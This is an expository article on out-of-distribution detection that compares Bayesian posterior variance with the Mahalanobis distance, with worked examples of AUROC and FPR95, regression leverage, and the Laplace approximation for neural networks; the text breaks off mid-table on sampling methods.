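# Parameter-posterior variance and the Mahalanobis distance as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs

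## The detection task and the argument for using posterior variance

A trained neural network returns an output for every input of the right format. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs will label an airplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of catching such inputs while the network is in use, so that a person or a back-up system can handle them. Most methods compute a number for each input that should be large when the input is unlike the training data. One Bayesian method keeps many versions of the network that all fit the training data and measures how widely their outputs spread for the input. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes less computation, measures how far the network's internal representation of the input lies from its representations of the training data.

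### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is improbable under the distribution that produced the training data, or if it lies outside that distribution's support, the set of inputs the distribution can produce. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use this definition of OOD without claiming it is the right one. They argue that we can't judge whether a detection method is justified without first fixing a definition, and the field has not agreed on one.

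The difficulty is that "improbable" is ambiguous. Suppose an engineer calls an input ID when it falls in a region that holds 95% of the probability. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions qualify. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of the probability, but so does the entire line except the interval from about −0.063 to 0.063.

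The region where the probability density is highest, which is the natural choice, depends on how the data are encoded, because density is probability per unit of volume and re-encoding can change volumes. For example, an adult height of 210 cm is rare and has a low density. Replacing each height by its percentile loses no information, but percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so every height then has the same density. Le Lan and Dinh also construct re-encodings that give each point any chosen density, which can reverse the ranking of inputs.

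In high dimensions, the point of highest density can also be unlike typical samples. A standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, is densest at its centre, but nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about 28 (the square root of 784) from the centre. One fix is to test whether an input's density is typical of the distribution, rather than whether it is high. D'Angelo and Henning object that typicality properly applies to sets of inputs, while a detector has to classify each input individually.

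Some researchers would change the detection target. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) find that the term covers transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and they warn that progress on one of these can be mistaken for progress on all four. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guerin et al. (2022) argue that a monitor should catch wrong predictions, whether or not the input is OOD. An OOD detector can miss harmful errors on familiar inputs, and it can flag unusual inputs that do no harm because the network classifies them correctly.

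### New appearances and new classes

New inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In a semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes that the training data did not contain, like the airplane shown to the cat-and-dog network, so none of the network's labels is correct. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a semantic shift also changes the distribution of the inputs, since new classes bring new images.

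Most benchmarks for image classifiers count only new classes as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) argues that a good classifier should recognise a familiar class in an unfamiliar style, so a detector should accept the image. Under the definition by probability, however, a night-time street is OOD for a model that has seen only daylight, so such a benchmark would count a correct detection as an error. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of nearly 40 detection methods and their combinations, therefore includes a separate "full-spectrum" setting, which considers detection together with the network's ability to cope with changed appearances.

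OOD inputs also differ in how hard they are to detect. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, as a new breed of dog does for a network trained on other breeds. Far OOD inputs, such as random noise, hardly resemble it. The usual test with ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, separates near from far by convention. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), a paper on a detector called SCALE, follows this convention by using the image sets SSB-hard and NINCO as near OOD, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far OOD. "Near" can mean similar in appearance or similar in meaning, and an input can be similar in one way but not the other. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines its categories of OOD data by these two kinds of similarity.

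### From a score to a decision

A detector needs a score and a threshold. The score is a function that assigns each input a number, with larger numbers for more unusual inputs. To set the threshold, the engineer computes the score for ID inputs that were not used in training and picks a value that, say, 95% of them do not exceed. This requires no OOD examples, which matters because nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will occur. The detector rejects any input whose score exceeds the threshold, so it wrongly rejects about 5% of ID inputs. How many OOD inputs it wrongly accepts depends on the score.

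Researchers evaluate a score with two standard metrics, computed on a test set that mixes ID and OOD inputs. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate". *OpenOOD* (2022) and most of the field treat ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID.

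Both figures are easy to work out by hand. Here are ten inputs, five of each kind, in order of their scores:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

For AUROC, pair every OOD input with every ID input, which makes 25 pairs, and count the pairs in which the OOD input has the higher score. The OOD input at 4 beats three ID inputs. Those at 6 and 7 beat four each, and those at 9 and 10 beat all five. The total is 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21, so AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. (A tie would count as half.)

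FPR95 is the fraction of OOD inputs accepted at the lowest threshold that accepts at least 95% of the ID inputs. Accepting four of the five ID inputs would be only 80%, so the threshold must accept all five, which puts it at 8. Three of the five OOD inputs (4, 6 and 7) fall below 8, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%.

The ID input at 8 accounts for most of the detector's errors. If its score were 3.5, the threshold would drop to 5 and the detector would miss only the OOD input at 4. FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%, and AUROC would rise from 0.84 to 0.96. AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD inputs, whereas FPR95 depends heavily on the few most unusual ID inputs, so a detector can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

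### The parameter posterior

The parameters of a network are the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training ends with one setting of them, $w$. A Bayesian treatment keeps a whole distribution. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, which states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that the setting gives to the training labels:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

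Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. The result, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$, is the parameter posterior: the probability distribution over the parameters once one has taken the training data into account. For a new input $x^*$, the Bayesian prediction averages over it:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

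In practice, one draws perhaps thirty parameter settings from the posterior, runs the input through the network with each setting, and averages the predictions. The exact posterior of a neural network is infeasible to compute, so the settings come from an approximation to it.

Two kinds of uncertainty enter that average. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when one knows the right model. For example, a photograph may be too blurred to tell a cat from a dog, and more training data will not sharpen it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. For example, someone who knows only the sale prices of small flats can draw many price curves through them. The curves coincide for small flats but give very different prices for a mansion.

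The averaged prediction alone is not enough to distinguish ambiguous images from OOD ones. Suppose three parameter settings drawn from the posterior all give a probability of 0.5 that a blurred animal is a cat, so the average is 0.5. For another image, the three settings give 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, which also average 0.5. The settings disagree only in the second case. D'Angelo and Henning therefore measure uncertainty by how much the settings disagree, so that an ambiguous but familiar image is not mistaken for an OOD one.

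Posterior variance is such a measure. It is the variance of the network's output at one input over parameters drawn from the posterior. The output is the predicted value in regression and usually the logit in classification, which is the number the network computes before converting it to a probability. The three logits for the blurred animal are all 0, so their variance is 0. The logits for the other image are about 4.6, 0 and −4.6, so their variance is about 14.

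### The argument and its history

The case for posterior variance as an OOD score has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The posterior concentrates on parameter settings that fit the training data. At inputs like those in the training set, the data constrain the output, so these settings give nearly the same output.
2. At inputs unlike those in the training set, the data leave the output open, so the same settings give different outputs.
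3. Posterior variance is therefore small at ID inputs and large at OOD inputs, and a threshold on it will separate them.

The price curves have this shape. D'Angelo and Henning state the requirement in nearly the same terms, that hypotheses should agree on ID inputs and disagree on OOD inputs, but they deny that Bayesian inference guarantees it and give a counterexample with only two hypotheses.

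The idea goes back to work David MacKay published in 1992. For regression, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) put error bars on a network's parameters and output. Its companion paper, *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (MacKay, 1992), argued that a classifier should average its output over the posterior, and gave a simple approximation to this average that moderates the output of the single most probable network. According to *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), MacKay observed high uncertainty in regions without training data in experiments that year.

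Three years later, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, sought a theoretical explanation for the observation. Intuitively, they wrote, error bars are large everywhere before any data are seen, then shrink near the data points and stay large further away. For regression models that are linear in their parameters, they proved that a single data point reduces the variance around it to less than twice the noise variance. They also found that where data are plentiful, the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training inputs. Experiments with one- and two-dimensional inputs, some using small neural networks, supported this. They say the inverse relation holds at best where data are dense, which leaves open how the variance behaves in the empty regions where OOD inputs lie.

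Kristiadi and colleagues later cited MacKay's observation as a reason to hope that Bayesian methods could fix the overconfidence of modern networks far from their training data, and they analyzed binary classifiers mathematically. D'Angelo and Henning list seven papers from 2017 to 2021 that introduce a new posterior approximation and evaluate it on OOD benchmarks, which makes sense only if the true posterior is itself a good OOD detector. D'Angelo or Henning co-wrote two of the seven. Ensembles rest on a similar idea. Several networks are trained separately, and their disagreement is treated as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists ensembles and Bayesian methods among the popular ways to improve detection.

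### Why the comparison needs a baseline

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance of a point from a mean, measured in each direction in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction. OOD detectors commonly use its square, which ranks inputs identically and often goes by the same name. A network's features are the vector that its second-to-last layer computes from an input, and the Mahalanobis score is the smallest squared distance from these features to any class mean. Computing the score requires one trained network and no posterior over the network's parameters.

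A detector that uses posterior variance needs a posterior on top of the trained network, so it has to beat a score of this kind to justify the extra computation. A high AUROC alone is not enough. Mukhoti and colleagues observe that the best methods already get nearly perfect results on the standard test sets, whose difference from the training data is arbitrary, so an AUROC of 0.98 may only mean that the OOD inputs were easy to detect. Simple scores are also hard to beat. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline that treats an input as OOD when the network assigns a low probability to its predicted class, and Li and colleagues find it still highly competitive after nearly a decade of more elaborate methods. If posterior variance and the Mahalanobis score both reach an AUROC of 0.90 on the same inputs, the posterior has not improved on the ranking available from one trained network.

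## Linear regression, where the two scores are the same

A linear regression model predicts a number as a constant, called the intercept, plus a weighted sum of the input's variables. For this model the posterior variance has an exact formula, and the Mahalanobis distance appears inside it. With $n$ training points and label noise of variance $s^2$, the posterior variance of the prediction $f(x^*)$ is

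$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x^*) \mid \mathcal{D}] = s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{D}{n-1}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance of $x^*$ from the mean of the training inputs. The formula assumes a flat prior, which treats all parameter settings as equally plausible before any data arrive. Since $n$ and $s^2$ are the same for every input, the variance depends only on $D$ and increases with it. The two scores therefore rank all inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any test set.

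### Deriving the formula

Write the model as $y_i = b + w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. It helps to measure the inputs from their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$f(x) = a + w^\top (x - \bar{x}), \qquad a = b + w^\top \bar{x}$$

These are the same lines or planes as before, but the constant is now $a$, the prediction at the mean, instead of $b$, the prediction at zero. A prior that is flat over $b$ and $w$ is also flat over $a$ and $w$.

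Under a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to the probability of the training labels:

$$p(a, w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - a - w^\top(x_i - \bar{x})\right)^2\right)$$

The exponent is quadratic in the parameters, so the posterior is Gaussian. The covariance of a Gaussian is the inverse of the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of its negative log density. If $u_i$ is the vector made of a 1 followed by $x_i - \bar{x}$, that curvature is $\sum_i u_i u_i^\top / s^2$, and the sum has a simple form:

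$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i u_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} n & 0 \\ 0 & (n-1)\,C \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left entry is the sum of $n$ ones, which is $n$. The off-diagonal entries are sums of deviations from the mean, so they are zero. The bottom-right block is the sum of the products of the deviations, which is $n-1$ times the sample covariance matrix $C$ by definition.

Inverting the two blocks separately gives $a$ a posterior variance of $s^2/n$ and $w$ a posterior covariance of $s^2 C^{-1}/(n-1)$, with no correlation between them. The prediction at $x^*$ is $a + w^\top(x^* - \bar{x})$, and the variances of uncorrelated terms add:

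$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x^*) \mid \mathcal{D}] = \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{s^2}{n-1}\,(x^* - \bar{x})^\top C^{-1} (x^* - \bar{x})$$

The product at the end is $D$. The derivation requires $C$ to have an inverse, so no input variable may be constant or an exact linear combination of the others.

The first term comes from uncertainty about the height of the plane and is the same everywhere. The second comes from uncertainty about its tilt, which matters more the further $x^*$ lies from the mean. The data determine the tilt more precisely in directions where the training inputs are more spread out, so a given distance from the mean adds less variance in those directions. The Mahalanobis distance discounts distance in those directions in the same way.

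Statisticians call the bracketed term in the formula, $\frac{1}{n} + \frac{D}{n-1}$, the leverage of the input and write it $h$. For a training input, the leverage is how much its fitted value changes when its label changes by one unit.

### One cloud of data

As an example, a training set has 101 inputs with two uncorrelated variables. Both variables have mean zero, and their variances are 4 and 0.25. The inputs (4, 0) and (0, 4) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but (4, 0) is two standard deviations away, so $D = 16/4 = 4$, while (0, 4) is eight standard deviations away, so $D = 16/0.25 = 64$.

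| Input | $D$ | $1/n$ | $D/(n-1)$ | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 $s^2$ |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 $s^2$ |
| (0, 4) | 64 | 0.010 | 0.640 | 0.650 $s^2$ |

If the cloud is Gaussian, about one ID input in seven has a $D$ above 4, and almost none has a $D$ above 64. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about $D = 6$, which corresponds to a posterior variance of about 0.070 $s^2$. With this threshold, both scores accept (4, 0) and reject (0, 4).

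The variance of a new label is the variance of the prediction plus the noise variance $s^2$. Adding $s^2$ changes the last two rows to 1.050 $s^2$ and 1.650 $s^2$. Their ranking stays the same, but their ratio falls from 13 to about 1.6 because the same aleatoric uncertainty is added to both.

### What the labels and the prior change

The posterior covariance contains no $y_i$. The labels determine where the posterior peaks, but its width depends only on the training inputs and $s^2$. If an engineer shuffles the labels at random among the 101 inputs, the fitted plane changes, but with $s^2$ held fixed the posterior variance at (0, 4) is still 0.650 $s^2$. If the engineer instead estimates $s^2$ from the errors of the fit, the shuffled labels will usually give a larger estimate. This multiplies the variance at every input by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the inputs rank. In this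 model, then, the labels don't help the posterior variance detect OOD inputs, and the Mahalanobis distance is no worse a detector for ignoring them.

A Gaussian prior does change the ranking. Suppose each slope has a prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, while the prior on $a$ stays flat. The textbook chapter *Regression* derives the posterior covariance for a general Gaussian prior, and notes that the MAP estimate is then the one that statisticians know as ridge regression. In the present case the posterior variance becomes

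$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + (x^* - \bar{x})^\top\left[(n-1)\,C + \frac{s^2}{\tau^2} I\right]^{-1}(x^* - \bar{x})\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is still a Mahalanobis distance, but with $s^2/((n-1)\tau^2)$ added to the training variance in every direction. With $\tau^2 = s^2/25$, the example's variances of 4 and 0.25 become 4.25 and 0.5. The narrow direction changes most, since the data say least about the slope there. The posterior variance at (0, 4) drops from 0.650 $s^2$ to 0.330 $s^2$, while at (15, 0) it only drops from 0.572 $s^2$ to 0.539 $s^2$. Under the flat prior (0, 4) was the more unusual of the two inputs, and now (15, 0) is.

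If the training inputs did not vary along the second axis, a flat prior would give an infinite variance for any input off the first axis. The Gaussian prior makes the variance finite, with the second axis contributing $\tau^2$ times the squared distance along it. A Gaussian prior on the original intercept $b$ also moves the point of lowest variance from the training mean towards zero.

### Leverage as an outlier diagnostic

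Statisticians used leverage to find unusual inputs long before anyone applied posterior variance to neural networks. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit John Tukey with introducing them to the technique about ten years earlier. The hat matrix turns the vector of labels $y$ into the fitted values $\hat{y}$ ("y-hat"), and its diagonal entries are the leverages of the training points. Hoaglin and Welsch treat the labels as random, with no prior or posterior, and find that each fitted value has variance $s^2$ times its leverage, the same variance that the flat prior gives.

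They also show that each training point's leverage lies between 0 and 1, and that the average is $p/n$, where $p$ is the number of parameters including the intercept. Their rule of thumb is to give special attention to any point with leverage above $2p/n$. In their example, they predict the strength of ten wooden beams from specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 is not extreme on either input, at about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean in specific gravity and 1.0 below in moisture. But the denser beams tend to be drier, and beam 4 is both light and dry, so its leverage is 0.604, just above the cutoff of 0.6. The formula then gives $D = 9 \times (0.604 - 0.1) \approx 4.5$, whereas ignoring the correlation would give only 1.8.

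SAS's *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance* credits the formula linking leverage and Mahalanobis distance to a 1990 paper by Rousseeuw and Van Zomeren. UCLA's *How to compute Mahalanobis distance* uses the formula to convert leverages into Mahalanobis distances. It takes the leverages from a regression on 21 data points, subtracts 1/21, multiplies by 20 and takes the square root. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, called the number of competing diagnostics "bewilderingly large" and concluded that three measures and some graphs were enough.

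Rousseeuw and Van Zomeren warned that neither leverage nor the Mahalanobis distance is entirely safe, because several outliers can mask one another by stretching the covariance matrix in their direction, which makes each look ordinary. If a training set contains ten copies of the same strange input, none can have a leverage above 0.1. A detector built from contaminated training data will therefore tend to accept new inputs that resemble the contamination.

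The formula also works for inputs outside the training set, whose leverage can exceed 1. *Outliers and Influential Observations*, a chapter of online course notes, uses it to detect "hidden extrapolation", where each variable is within its usual range but the combination is new. Its example model predicts body fat from triceps and midarm measurements. A woman with values of 19.5 and 29 has a leverage of 0.175, which is within the range of leverages in the training data. A woman with values of 14 and 30 has a leverage of 0.504, higher than that of any training point.

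Chemists routinely make the same check when they use regression models to predict a compound's properties from its structure. Under principles that the OECD adopted in 2004, such a model should have a defined "applicability domain", the set of compounds for which it is reliable. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, describe leverage as a recommended way to draw the boundary, usually at $3p/n$. *Linear Residual Network Modeling for Anti-HIV-1 Activity Prediction* is a recent example from drug design. The statistics program JMP uses leverage as its default extrapolation measure for least-squares models. According to JMP's *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025), the user can set the cutoff as a multiple of the average leverage or of the largest leverage in the training data.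 All of these checks use posterior variance to detect OOD inputs, up to the factor $s^2$.

Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, extends leverage to any Bayesian model. Two parameter settings drawn independently from the posterior each predict a label distribution for the input. The Bayesian leverage is the average, over many such pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ. In linear regression, two settings that predict $f_1$ and $f_2$ have a divergence of $(f_1 - f_2)^2/(2s^2)$. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, so the Bayesian leverage is the posterior variance divided by $s^2$, which is the classical leverage. Plummer suggests that a classifier might use Bayesian leverage to detect inputs from new classes and refuse to answer when it exceeds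 some cutoff.

### What the identity needs

The two scores are the same only if the noise variance is constant. Otherwise, the posterior gives less weight to noisier labels, while the Mahalanobis distance weights all training inputs equally. For example, if half the inputs are at −1 with noise variance 1 and the other half are at +1 with noise variance 9, the Mahalanobis distance is lowest at the training mean, 0, but the posterior variance is lowest at −0.8, close to the more reliable labels.

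The two scores still agree when the model is wrong, but the variance becomes a poor guide to the size of the error. Bayesian linear regression is often too certain when the model is too simple, according to the University of Edinburgh course notes *Gaussian processes*. Suppose the true curve is $y = x^2$, and an analyst fits a straight line to 101 points spaced evenly between −1 and 1, with noise of known standard deviation 0.1. At $x = 10$ the line predicts about 0.34 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.17, but the true value is 100. The leverage there is 2.9, far above the $2p/n$ cutoff of 0.04, so a detector still flags the input. The standard deviation is far too small to use as an error bar, however, and more training points in the same interval would shrink it further.

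The most important condition for OOD detection is that the training data form a single cluster. Suppose 50 inputs lie around −5 and 50 around +5, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall mean is 0, where there are no data.

| Input | Distance to nearest cluster centre, in cluster standard deviations | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.010 $s^2$ |
| 5 | 0 | 0.020 $s^2$ |
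| 10 | 10 | 0.050 $s^2$ |

The variance is lowest in the empty middle between the clusters, where it is half the variance at the centre of either cluster. If every OOD input fell between −3 and 3, and every ID input lay within 2 units of its cluster's centre, the AUROC would be 0, which is worse than guessing. The identity still holds here, so the Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean fails in the same way.

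The posterior is correct given its assumptions. If the true relation is a straight line, the two clusters constrain the line between them, and the prediction at 0 is the most reliable one. Posterior variance measures how well the data determine the output under the model, and the output can be well determined even when the input is unlike anything in the training set.

Other scores do detect the gap. Class-wise scores measure the Mahalanobis distance from each cluster's own mean, which gives $D = 100$ at 0. JMP offers the distance to the nearest training point as an alternative to leverage. Sahigara and colleagues write that a main feature of methods that estimate the density of the training inputs is that they can find empty regions inside the data.

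## Computing posterior variance for a neural network

A neural network has no exact formula for its posterior variance, because its output is not linear in its parameters. The Laplace approximation replaces the parameter posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and the variance is then calculated much as in linear regression. The alternative is to produce many networks and measure how much their outputs differ.

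### The Laplace procedure

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe how to apply the approximation to a network that someone has already trained. For a single output, such as the logit of a two-class classifier, there are six steps:

1. Train the network to its MAP estimate $\hat{w}$, the single most probable parameter setting. Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, aims at this setting. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and some variance $\tau^2$.
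2. Compute the curvature $H$ of the training loss at $\hat{w}$: the second derivatives of the loss, summed over the training set, for every pair of parameters.
3. Add the prior precision $1/\tau^2$ to each diagonal entry of $H$.
4. Invert the result to get the covariance of the parameters, $C = (H + I/\tau^2)^{-1}$. (In the previous section $C$ was the covariance of the inputs.)
5. For a new input, compute the gradient $g$, which holds the rate at which the output changes with each parameter.
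6. Report $g^\top C g$.

Steps 1 to 4 happen once, and steps 5 and 6 for each new input.

The loss is the negative log probability of the labels plus the penalty, so the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\text{loss}}$. The slope of the loss is zero at $\hat{w}$, so a small change $\delta$ in the parameters raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top(H + I/\tau^2)\,\delta$. The posterior is therefore approximately Gaussian with covariance $C$. The same change moves the output by about $g^\top\delta$, which has variance $g^\top C g$. For linear regression, both approximations are exact, and the procedure gives the formula from the previous section.

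The scale of the loss is easy to get wrong. Training code usually minimises the average loss plus $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. Multiplying this objective by the number of training examples, $n$, converts the average loss to the summed loss and gives a prior precision of $n\alpha$. With 50,000 images and $\alpha = 0.0005$, that is 25. Adding 25 to the curvature of the *average* loss gives the prior 50,000 times too much weight, which can change how inputs rank by variance.

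### Why the calculation treats the network as linear

The exact curvature has two parts for each training point. One comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the output. The other is the point's residual multiplied by the second derivatives of the network itself. That second part is expensive to compute, and it can make $H$ imply negative variances. Most implementations drop it and keep

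$$H \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, g_i g_i^\top$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the output at training point $i$ and $r_i$ is the curvature of the loss there, which is $1/s^2$ in regression. This is the Gauss–Newton approximation. For the usual losses it equals the Fisher information matrix, so the literature uses both names.

The dropped part would be zero if the output were linear in the parameters. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2021), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, therefore argue that the approximation replaces the network with $f(x, \hat{w}) + g^\top(w - \hat{w})$, which is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. Predictions should then come from this linearised network too, because drawing weights from the Laplace Gaussian and running them through the original network mixes two models.

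Their example is a classifier with logit $5\tanh(wx + b)$, trained on points whose class switches from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. Under the true posterior, $w$ is positive and every curve rises. The Gaussian approximation is symmetric and gives some probability to negative $w$, where the original network predicts a falling curve. Including these curves in the average makes the prediction underfit. The linearised network, with the same Gaussian, gives predictions close to those from the true posterior.

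### Making the matrix small enough

For a network with ten million parameters, $H$ has $10^{14}$ entries and takes up about 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry, so practical methods keep only part of it.

The diagonal version keeps one number per parameter and ignores correlations. Suppose that, after step 3, a two-parameter model has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 99 \\ 99 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

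The data determine the sum of these parameters well and their difference poorly, so an input with gradient (1, 1) has a variance of 0.01, while one with gradient (1, −1) has a variance of 2. The diagonal version gives both inputs the same variance, 0.02.

The Kronecker-factored version keeps one block per layer and writes each block as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this reduces the block from 69 billion entries to about half a million. The approximation ignores correlations between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs.

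The last-layer version applies the procedure only to the final layer's weights and treats all earlier weights as known. It therefore ignores uncertainty about the features, so two inputs with the same features get the same variance, however different the inputs are.

Daxberger and colleagues compared these options on standard image sets. Diagonal versions did significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones. Applying the procedure to only the last layer of a trained network usually worked better than applying it to all layers, which they attribute to less underfitting. They recommend a Kronecker-factored last layer as the default.

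### The last layer gives a kind of Mahalanobis distance

Write $\varphi$ for the features of an input. The last layer computes $f = w^\top\varphi$, so the gradient of the output with respect to $w$ is $\varphi$ itself. Substituting this into the procedure gives

$$\operatorname{Var}[f] = \varphi^\top C \varphi, \qquad C = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top + \frac{1}{\tau^2} I\right)^{-1}$$

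Like the Mahalanobis distance, this divides each direction by how far the training data extend in it. But it measures the extent from zero instead of from the mean, and it contains no class means. In one dimension, suppose the training features have mean 10 and standard deviation 1, so their average square is 101. With equal weights $r_i$ and a very wide prior, the variance is proportional to $\varphi^2/101$:

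| Feature value | Squared Mahalanobis distance | $\varphi^2/101$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 16 | 1.94 |

Larger features get a larger variance whether or not they are unusual, and an input ten standard deviations from the mean has the lowest variance.

Most last layers also have an intercept, and appending a 1 to every feature vector includes it. With a flat prior on the intercept, the variance is centred on a mean of the training features, as in linear regression. This mean weights each training point in proportion to $r_i$ and is the single centre for all the classes.

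### What changes in a two-class classifier

A two-class classifier converts its logit $f$ into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$. For a label $y$ of 0 or 1, the loss is $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$. Its first derivative with respect to $f$ is $p - y$, and its second is $p(1-p)$. Each training point therefore enters $H$ with weight $r_i = p_i(1-p_i)$. The weight is 0.25 for an ambiguous point, with a probability of 0.5, and 0.001 for one classified with a probability of 0.999, so one ambiguous image counts as much as 250 confident ones. Unlike in linear regression, the labels affect the posterior's width, because they determine how confident the fitted network is.

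For example, suppose a classifier has three features, no intercept and a prior variance of 6.9. The training set has a thousand images with features (1, 0, 0), all from class 1, and ten images with features (0, 1, 0), five from each class. The third feature is 0 in every training image. The MAP weights are (6.9, 0, 0), so the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.999 for the first group and 0.5 for the second.

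The first group adds 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0 to the curvature, and the second adds 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. After adding the prior precision of 1/6.9 = 0.145, the logit variances are 1/1.145 = 0.87 for the first group and 1/2.645 = 0.38 for the second. The first group has more than twice the variance of the second, even though its kind of image appears 100 times as often. An image with features (0, 0, 1) keeps the full prior variance of 6.9, so the score still flags it.

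A network with ten classes has ten logits, so their posterior covariance is a 10 × 10 matrix. A detector must reduce this matrix to one number, for instance by adding up the ten variances on its diagonal.

### Why the posterior is not locally Gaussian

The simplest two-layer network computes $f(x) = abx$ from two weights, $a$ and $b$. If training ends at $a = b = 1$, every other pair whose product is 1, such as (2, 0.5), fits the data equally well. These pairs form a curved valley in the loss. More data narrows the valley but doesn't shorten it, so only the prior limits its length.

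A Gaussian can only extend in straight lines, so it approximates the valley by its tangent. The tangent contains the pair (3, −1), where the network computes $-3x$ instead of $x$. The linearised network still outputs $x$ there because the changes of +2 and −2 cancel, so linearised predictions can be good even when the Gaussian fits the posterior badly. Larger networks have many such valleys. For example, if each unit outputs the larger of zero and its input, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change any prediction.

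If the true function is zero, every pair with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$ fits, and the valley becomes a cross. At its centre the curvature is zero in every direction, so $H$ contains no information about the posterior's shape. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) plots the posterior of a similar model, $a\tanh(bx)$. The posterior is still far from Gaussian with 5,000 data points, even when the true parameters lie away from the cross.

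In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) describe the difference by the volume of parameter space near a minimum where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest value. For an ordinary minimum with two parameters, this volume is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume by the same factor. At the centre of the cross, the same reduction in $\varepsilon$ shrinks the volume by a factor of less than 10.

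### Sampling networks instead

Measuring the variance across several networks avoids both the Gaussian and the linear approximation, but most ways of producing the networks do not sample from the posterior itself.

| Method | How it produces a network | What it samples from |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Trains again from new random weights | The end points of training |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Switches off random units during prediction | The trained network with random units missing |
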